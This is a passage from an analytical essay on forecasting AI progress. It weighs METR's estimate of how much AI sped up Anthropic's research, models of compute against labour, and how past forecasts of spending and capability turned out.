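METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Naam's data on real work suggest that AI can improve at such tasks much faster than it becomes more useful. Growth may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

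On the other hand, Anthropic had reached a similar figure by itself. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

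Anthropic and METR used much of the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some acceleration is likely, but its size is uncertain, and the evidence covers only one company.

### How much more work do researchers get done?

If AI roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra calculates that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

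Improving methods takes compute as well as labour, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

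Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported a similar figure. In informal polls, they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

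A lower estimate comes from Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

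Kwa's estimate of two is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's figure of ten. But Cotra's figure depends on Anthropic's research compute growing no faster than before. If the company also bought more compute for experiments, its researchers needed less help from AI to produce the same acceleration.

### Who pays for the experiments?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is what happened. His reply to METR, dated 28 November, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

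progress in methods = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles labour and R&D compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If R&D compute also doubles, progress doubles.

A company in this position has good reason to buy the extra compute. With twice as many ideas ready to test, each additional chip adds 46% more progress. If the price per chip stays the same as the company buys more, it should keep adding chips until its compute has doubled too.

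Measured in doublings, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, splits the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI into 44 percentage points from AI itself and 36 from the compute that Anthropic bought to go with it. The other 20% remains unexplained.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this doesn't rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Some of its interviews fit Tadepalli's view. One researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another felt held back only by ideas and compute, no longer by writing code.

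Tadepalli considers it possible that METR credited AI with the effect of the extra compute because nobody would have bought that compute without AI. In that case, both figures could be right because they measure different things. Anthropic would have lost the whole gain without AI, but would have kept only the 1.46-fold speed-up without the money for more chips.

### What does extra compute cost?

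Tadepalli's split assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last, which he admits is probably false. We can test how much this matters. Suppose that the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises by a factor of m each time the company doubles its compute. It should add compute until the last unit is worth only what it costs, which gives

increase in compute = K^(0.55 ÷ (0.55 + log₂ m))

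where K is the increase in labour. If AI doubles labour, K is 2.

| Rise in marginal cost per doubling of compute | Increase in compute | Increase in progress | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00× | 2.00× | 55% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.40× | 1.70× | 72% |
| 2-fold | 1.28× | 1.64× | 78% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.23× | 1.60× | 81% |

The last row matches the figure Barlark reports from the post, where AI's share reaches 80% only if marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold per doubling. If labour and compute can't easily replace each other, more ideas are of little use without more tests, so AI's share is lower, staying below 75% even if marginal cost rises fourfold.

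Anthropic's marginal cost of compute has certainly risen, as its expensive short-term contracts show. The company can also take chips from customers to use for research, but it then loses what those customers would have paid. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.50 in the first half of 2025 to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, while its quarterly spending on compute rose about 8.5-fold, or three doublings. If lost revenue is the real cost of a chip used for research, that cost rose about 1.5-fold with each doubling of spending.

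This estimate puts AI's share at 72%, but it is rough because average revenue may differ from what one more chip would bring in. If a fifth of the acceleration had other causes, as METR guesses, AI's share of the whole acceleration is 57%, between Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80%.

Anthropic's accounts also show that its spending on compute rose above its earlier trend. Between 2023 and the first half of 2025, this spending grew about 3.9-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it was $9.9 billion, 31% more. If research had kept the same share of compute and prices had followed their old trend, the extra 31% would have raised progress by about 13%. Short-term contracts are expensive, so the true gain was probably smaller.

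Tadepalli's split holds only if R&D compute is 74% above its old trend. Anthropic could have reached that level by moving chips from customers to research, for example by raising research's share from half to two thirds. Tadepalli expects frontier developers to review this division constantly. But Anthropic also used many more chips to serve its fast-growing sales.

The accounts therefore suggest that extra compute contributed less than Tadepalli estimates, though they can't rule out his view. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. A series of such figures would show whether the share used for research has grown.

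### Small training runs and large bills

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in response to METR's assessment that many of its conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 4 December, he and another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, released some figures relevant to the same question.

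McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. xAI had used about five times that amount for Grok 4 a year earlier. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, although he calls compute an important foundation of research, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports.

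Kaplan's figures compare models' AECI scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning for such gains. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he released the data to argue against OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss as a speed limit for the industry. He may therefore have picked examples that suit his case.

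These figures support METR's finding that bigger training runs did not cause the acceleration, but they don't show that progress has become cheap. Assuming a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. The rest paid for serving customers, other training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with research.

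The agents are a large expense. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that more than 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's R&D and collaborated with staff on about 90% of their work. At a hypothetical price of $10 an hour each, 30,000 agents would cost about $2.6 billion a year. Tadepalli's formula doesn't show that its AI labour also has to be paid for out of a computing budget.

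### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

METR's results surprised forecasters who had modelled this process in detail. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which is consistent with 80% of a doubling (2^0.8, or 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

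Their main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, a system so capable that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at 50%. All of them now expect it in 2027, assuming developers don't deliberately slow down much.

Lifland and colleagues reached this view by several methods. Extending the trend in how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work gives mid-2028, and extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated gives late 2027. When the team kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's speed-up of 1.7, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the date later, because it implied slower growth since then.

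The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. The methods also depend on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. If Tadepalli's figure of 44% is right, AI alone has sped up progress only 1.36-fold. That is much closer to what Greenblatt expected, and a forecast that started from that speedup would give later dates.

Cotra also considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner. She says that extrapolating this naively leads to superintelligence within a year. But she explains that the compounding could stop because new methods get harder to find and a company's human staff grows only at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace.

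*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR presents as a model of AI's effect on AI research, examines whether this feedback can be strong enough to sustain itself. The answer depends on money. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of methods takes twice as much research as the last. To keep the pace steady, people and AI together have to do twice as much work for each doubling if the company also doubles its R&D compute, but about 3.5 times as much (2^(1 ÷ 0.55)) if compute stays flat.

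If AI labour grows by more than that with each doubling, progress speeds up even on a fixed budget. If it grows less, progress slows until the company buys more compute. Anthropic's staff say their speed-up doubled within a few months, but the redactions hide how much methods improved in that time, so outsiders can't tell which case applies. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

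### Does AI replace money or make it go further?

AI could let a developer spend less if it were content with its old pace. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling labour has the same effect as multiplying R&D compute by 2.3, so a developer whose labour AI had doubled could cut its R&D compute by 57% without slowing down. No frontier developer seems to be doing this. Anthropic has already contracted for much more compute next year, and each extra chip now adds more progress than it used to.

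AI research can also help pay for more chips, because better models bring in revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls this loop a flywheel. A competitor with less money benefits less, because it can't test as many ideas and may not have access to the best internal models.

The evidence so far suggests that AI mostly raises the return on money. Halving R&D compute would slow progress in methods by 27% with or without AI's help, because the formula gives compute the same weight in both cases. But if AI has doubled the pace, a developer making that cut would lose twice as much progress each year.

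Money would matter less if AI became much better at predicting which experiments will fail. Developers could then run fewer experiments, and progress would depend less on compute. But so far, Anthropic's researchers say AI lets them test more ideas at once and makes them want more compute.

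## Which drivers did past forecasts get wrong?

Forecasters of AI progress can be wrong about inputs, for example by underestimating how much developers will spend, or about what those inputs will achieve. A missed date alone doesn't show which mistake they made. To tell, we need people who predicted both, as participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did in 2022.

### Spending on the largest training run

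The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and 89 experts, mostly on risks to humanity. They discussed the questions in teams and could revise their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

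*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 as $35 million, though only about 30 of them answered. In a companion post, Hadshar used each group's forecasts for 2024 and 2050 to calculate the yearly growth it expected, and compared that with Epoch AI's May 2023 assumption, which extended past trends. The table carries each forecast forward to 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million to train.

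| Forecast | Starting point | Yearly growth | Implied cost in 2025 | How many times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million in 2024 | 6.4–11% | $37–39 million | 13 |
| Experts | $60 million in 2024 | 5.7–19.5% | $63–72 million | 7–8 |
| Epoch AI | $60 million in 2023 | 34–91% | $108–220 million | 2–5 |

All three forecasts were too low, but Epoch AI's growth rates were much closer than the others. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. That is growth of about 100% a year, just above the top of Epoch AI's range.

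The ranges are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's is an 80% interval, while the tournament's come from participants' very low and very high forecasts. The tournament's growth rates are also averages over 26 years, which can hide faster growth at the start. A comment under Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* gives $100 million as the median forecast for 2030. Reaching that from $35 million in 2024 requires growth of 19% a year, but this raises the figure for 2025 only to $42 million.

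The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years and reach about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4's training run cost more than that in 2025.

Part of the problem was an outdated starting point. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the tournament closed, but outsiders didn't know the cost, which Epoch AI later estimated at about $50 million. A superforecaster who had known that figure and assumed 11% annual growth would have predicted $68 million for 2025, still too low by a factor of seven, so the growth rate was the bigger mistake.

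Tournament participants who expected slow growth in training costs noted that these had stayed around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers seemed likely to run short of text to train on. Many applied a modest multiplier to current costs. One team mentioned "strong competition between players with deep pockets" as a reason for higher spending, but most participants gave competition little weight, and the experts lowered their initial forecasts after discussion.

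The question also left out most of the spending. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only about $500 million, or a tenth, of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

### How much can low spending explain?

Underestimating spending can move a forecast's predicted date back by decades. Hadshar entered the tournament's answers into an Epoch AI model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive, which the tournament defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year. The median year was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounted for more of this gap than any other input.

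The next gap was in how fast methods improve. Superforecasters expected efficiency to rise by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 each year, while Epoch AI assumed a factor of 1.6 to 4.5. This comparison is less direct because the tournament asked only about image classifiers.

Low inputs explain only part of the superforecasters' scepticism. With their inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave 3.75%. They must also have expected compute to achieve less than the model assumes, or doubted that even very capable AI would make the economy grow so fast.

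According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given only a 7% to 20% chance to the scores AI actually reached on three benchmarks, while experts had given 21% to 44%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

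Underestimating spending could entirely explain these misses. The Olympiad result came 2.7 years after the tournament ended. With spending growing 11% a year instead of 3.5-fold, the same progress would have taken 4.7 years if methods kept improving at their old rate, or 9.5 years if their improvement depended on compute as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. A superforecaster who expected this slower growth, but knew exactly how effective compute turns into capability, would have expected the gold medal between mid-2027 and spring 2032, and might well have given 2025 a very low probability.

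General pessimism about technology is a less likely explanation, because the same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

### Mathematics came early

An earlier surprise in mathematics is harder to attribute to spending alone. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best score was then about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%.

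Google built Minerva by training an existing language model further on technical text. Minerva answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. With a single attempt it scored about 34%, so choosing the most common answer added more points than the forecasters had expected from a whole year of progress. They may also have expected less investment than there was, which would make the gain per dollar less surprising than the score, but nobody can check this because they predicted scores and not budgets.

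The largest error comes from the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months later, but nobody had formally validated it by late October 2026, according to Todd. Thezvi reported a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is also a Millennium Prize problem. The computer check leaves little room for errors in the reasoning, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The Clay Institute requires general acceptance among mathematicians and waits at least two years after publication, so it can't award either prize before late 2028.

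If either solution holds, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late, and low expectations about spending can explain only part of that. If they had expected training budgets to stop growing in December 2024, and if methods depend on compute, they would have expected progress to slow to 22% of its former pace. What took 21 months at the former pace would then take about eight years, until around the end of 2032, which is still more than 20 years before 2054. On these assumptions, most of the error was about what AI could do with a given amount of compute.

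A later group of experts expected faster progress but still underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This target is easier than the one in the survey because helping counts as success. The experts also had nearly another year of progress to learn from.

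LEAP's participants underestimated both AI capability and revenue. Most expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of that year, but they passed $100 billion by July.

Many of the LEAP panel's forecasts are for 2030 or later, so it is too early to score them. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. One commenter disputes that this summary matches the experts' answers.

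### *AI 2027*: more revenue, slower progress

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn and overestimated how fast AI would progress. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research within a few years, and the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was reportedly earning around $65 billion a year by then, 71% more. But AI progress as a whole had moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so the 17 months to September brought 12 to 15 months of the predicted progress.

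Revenue is both an input to AI progress and a result of it. It is an input only in so far as it pays for research, and money that a company earns in September can't have paid for the models it is already selling. It is a result because it depends on how useful customers find those models. Revenue therefore isn't enough to show that the scenario underestimated inputs and overestimated what they would achieve. The scenario may simply have put AI's improvement at research before its success at earning money.

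The AI Futures Project made the 70% to 90% estimate itself, before it brought its forecasts forward in November. As Todd points out, *AI 2027* also described the single course of events that its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts. They therefore expected, on balance, somewhat slower progress than in the scenario.

### Todd's score for himself

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that if these leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

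His own forecasts show that someone can choose the right drivers and still underestimate the results. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and better software for running them as agents. So far all four have. But he also described what AI would be like by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, and about half of those descriptions were too cautious.

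After joining LEAP that August, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

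Todd admits two mistakes. The first was hedging between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, those trends rise by 8 and 15 points a year. A forecaster who took the midpoint would have expected 17 points of progress over 18 months, while the faster trend gave 22.5. That forecast would have been only about four months behind, so hedging alone can't explain a FrontierMath score that arrived more than three years early. Hedging was also reasonable in March 2025, when the faster trend was less than a year old.

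His second mistake was to think about scores in percentage points instead of log-odds. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large in percentage points as one from 10% to 12%, but in log-odds it is as large as one from 10% to nearly 19%. A forecaster who knows the trend exactly can still make this mistake when converting the trend into a score, so it isn't a mistake about inputs or what they achieve.

Todd scored his own predictions, so he also chose which ones to discuss and how strictly to judge the informal ones. His LEAP forecasts are better evidence because he had to give numbers in advance. By his count, three of them fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier developers by the end of 2026 may also have been too optimistic.

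He found that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred, but these errors are not fully independent. When AI in general speeds up, forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue all turn out too low. Dozens of misses may therefore reflect a single failure to foresee the acceleration since 2024.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts from the start of 2025 have a more balanced record. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict results for the end of that year. The respondents were hardly typical, since half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how accurate their predictions were.

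| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

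These forecasters predicted AI capabilities quite well but badly underestimated revenue. The survey they answered listed an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct figure, the more optimistic of them might have predicted that revenue would triple to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold in a year.

Forecasts were too optimistic about coding, though this may be partly because the benchmark contained faulty problems. Epoch AI doubted that these had held scores down, but based on OpenAI's later audit, the highest achievable score could be as low as 83.6%. The forecast score of 88% may therefore have been impossible for any model to reach.

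Some forecasters also overestimated spending on the largest training run. In 2020 Cotra predicted that it would cost $1 billion by 2025, about twice the estimated cost of training Grok 4. She became less confident in her prediction in 2022, after technology companies' share prices fell. Hadshar guessed $650 million, halfway between Cotra's main and conservative figures, which was only a third too high.

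Dario Amodei of Anthropic was further off. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites his statement that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within two years. OpenAI spent only about $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024, and Poleg's record was still in the hundreds of millions in July 2026. These estimates include only the share of a chip's cost used up during the run, and Amodei may have been counting more. But a gap of more than tenfold is hard to explain by accounting alone. Developers did find the money, but they spent much of it on experiments, later training and serving customers.

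Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus made a similar mistake in an earlier tournament with cash prizes. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute. This is the reverse of the error in the AI Digest survey, where forecasts of capability were better than forecasts of money. The Open Philanthropy analysis includes a warning that nobody else had thoroughly checked its results.

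AI researchers have also judged the pace well at times. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Overall, their predictions for the first six years were "just right". Those years came before the acceleration of 2024, so this result doesn't conflict with Todd's finding.

Counting the misses so far may overstate how often forecasters expected progress to be too slow. A prediction that AI will solve a famous problem in 2054 can prove too slow in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2054 has passed. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, don't have this bias, and they include some that were clearly too slow and others that were clearly too fast.

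## How should a forecaster weigh the drivers against each other?

Past forecasters have misjudged the inputs to AI progress, what those inputs would achieve, or both, so no method has proved fully reliable. The main methods differ in how well a forecaster must understand a trend before extending it.

### Trust the curve or explain it?

Some forecasters extend a trend even when they can't say what causes it, because new techniques have repeatedly kept curves rising after the old ones ran out, as sceptics had correctly predicted they would. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, some participants expected slow growth because developers seemed likely to run short of text. Developers then found another source of progress in reinforcement learning. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, calls steady exponential growth a reasonable default assumption for many AI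 measures.

The main objection to extrapolating is that trends do slow, and a new technique may not arrive just as the old one runs out. The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s, so a forecast that assumed the peak rate would continue would be badly wrong by now. Defenders of extrapolation can reply that the trend only needs to hold for a limited time. A time horizon of one working month is 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours, which would take little more than a year if the trend since 2023 continued.

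Other forecasters distrust any trend without a causal explanation, and Anthropic's revenue is an example of why. It rose 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Three more annual rises of that size would bring it to about $45 trillion in the first half of 2029, roughly four fifths of what the world now produces in six months. Something will slow this growth before then, but forecasters can't tell from the curve alone what will slow it or when.

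Forecasters who rely only on known causes tend to predict a slowdown too early, because today's obstacles are visible while the ways around them may not exist yet. They can partly correct for this by explaining why new techniques keep appearing. Several developers pay large research teams to look for them, and each expects to profit from finding one first. This explanation supports trusting the curve only as long as somebody keeps paying for the search. Money and rivalry are then reasons to expect the trend to continue at its old rate, but not to accelerate.

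### Forecasting the inputs first

An input-based forecast projects money, chips and methods, then estimates the capability they will produce. Epoch AI published one in 2023 using what it calls the Direct Approach. It estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Epoch AI's forecasting model starts with how much compute transformative AI would need. A scaling law predicts how closely a language model with a given amount of training compute can imitate human text. The closer the imitation, the more text a judge has to read to tell it from a human expert's writing. Epoch AI's central idea is that AI becomes transformative when a judge would need about as much text as a scientific paper contains, typically 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI also assumes that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as a perfect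 one, so people could need a whole paper to identify a language model that a perfect judge would identify after about 105 tokens.

The model then projects how much effective compute developers can buy each year. Spending on the largest training run grows quickly at first and levels off as it approaches a ceiling:

spending = L × (1 − e^(−S ÷ L))

S is what spending would be without a ceiling, and L is the ceiling, which Epoch AI sets as a share of world output. When S is far below L, spending is almost equal to S, and when S reaches L, spending is 63% of L. At 2023 output, Epoch AI's 80% range for the ceiling is about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for a single run.

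Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from its ranges. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of repetitions in which developers can afford enough compute by then. That probability is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median year of 2029. Epoch AI presents these results as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its own overall view.

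The best objection to this method is that it still extrapolates, because a forecaster has to project each input forward. Epoch AI's first growth rates for spending, which followed the largest training runs, proved too low. In October 2023 it switched to the trend for all significant runs, which gave 146% to 246% a year. Starting from $61 million in 2023, the new rates give $370–730 million in 2025, a range that includes Grok 4's estimated cost. But for 2026 they give $0.9–2.5 billion, more than any run had cost by July.

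The conversion from compute to capability is even less certain. The factor of 53 comes from a poll of Epoch AI's staff, who thought it could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 290.

Estimating each driver separately makes errors easier to find. If spending grows more slowly than expected, a forecaster can replace that one number and keep the rest. A forecaster who has only a trend line can't tell why the forecast was wrong.

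### Combining several measures

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used three trends to forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The project had relied on time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, so it added two other measures. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Revenue is what the leading developer earns in a year, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each measure, the forecasters estimate what level would correspond to an automated coder and when the trend will reach it.

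They give uplift the most weight. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so they extend the amount above 1:

wait = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. The table shows how much his answer depends on the present uplift and the doubling time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
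|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |

The uplift of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, which comes from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. METR thought this result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Self-reports are probably too high. As METR (2026) explains in a survey of AI use, people who report how much faster they work may include extra tasks that weren't worth doing before.

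All three measures gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three depend on the same underlying progress and the same people chose the numbers for each. The forecasters say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Eli Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his own uplift numbers.

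Using several measures is still worthwhile because one can fail while others remain usable. METR's time horizons became unreliable above 16 hours, but a forecaster could still follow revenue. The measures have also diverged. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts cites an earlier assessment of *AI 2027* in which revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level and uplift only 17%. A forecaster who followed only revenue would have thought the scenario was nearly on schedule.

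### Counting a cause twice

Forecasters who combine methods can easily count the same cause twice. The past trend already includes the effect of past competition, so forecasters should adjust for competition only if it is likely to change.

A rough calculation shows how large the mistake can be. Higher spending explains perhaps a third to a half of the growth in effective compute. If rivalry caused half of that spending growth (a guess), it accounts for 17% to 25% of the pace. As long as rivalry stays the same, the wait for a working-month horizon stays at 443 days. A forecaster who adds another 17% to 25% to the pace because competition is fierce gets 354 to 380 days, which is two to three months too early. If rivalry became 50% stronger, the wait would fall to 394–409 days.

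The same problem arises with AI's help in research. The trend behind the 443 days has a doubling time of 131 days. METR published it in January 2026, about three months after Anthropic's acceleration began, so it includes little of that acceleration. Research 1.5 times as fast would shorten the doubling time to 87 days, almost the same as METR's 89-day figure for the period since 2024. A forecaster who starts from 89 days and adds a 1.5-fold speed-up is predicting a doubling time of 59 days, and needs evidence for progress that fast.

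The AI Futures Project found a mistake of this kind in its own model, which assumed that human researchers would have achieved the current rate of progress without AI's help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute doubles three times a year without AI's help and four times with it, while time horizons double three times a year. The old model would have matched the three doublings of the horizon to the three doublings of compute without AI's help, implying that the horizon doubles each time compute does. With AI's help, compute doubles four times a year, so the model would have predicted four doublings of the horizon, even though the actual rate of three already includes that help.

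Forecasters can also double-count obstacles. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, considered whether AI's unreliable judgement might delay the automated coder. He noted that this problem has already held uplift down, so the uplift trend should include it. The forecast needs a further adjustment only if unreliable judgement starts to limit uplift more than it has so far.

News can also repeat what a forecaster already knows. After METR's report on Anthropic, thezvi complained that many people were only then updating their views, when they should have done so months earlier, after the companies themselves described how fast they were moving. Anyone who believed the companies then had less reason to change a forecast in November.

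A cut in capital expenditure, a fall in chip orders and slower growth in training compute may be one event at different stages. If so, it should lower a forecast only once. Spending and AI's help also overlap. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If that is right, a forecaster shouldn't add one speed-up for AI's help and another for the spending that went with it.

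### A worked forecast

A forecaster can avoid most of these mistakes by working in a fixed order:

1. Start from the trend, and note which years of data it covers.
2. Ask which inputs sustain it and how long developers have committed to them.
3. Adjust only for changes that the trend doesn't already include.
4. Adjust if developers target the task more or less than the tasks behind the trend.
5. Widen the range to allow for errors in the method.

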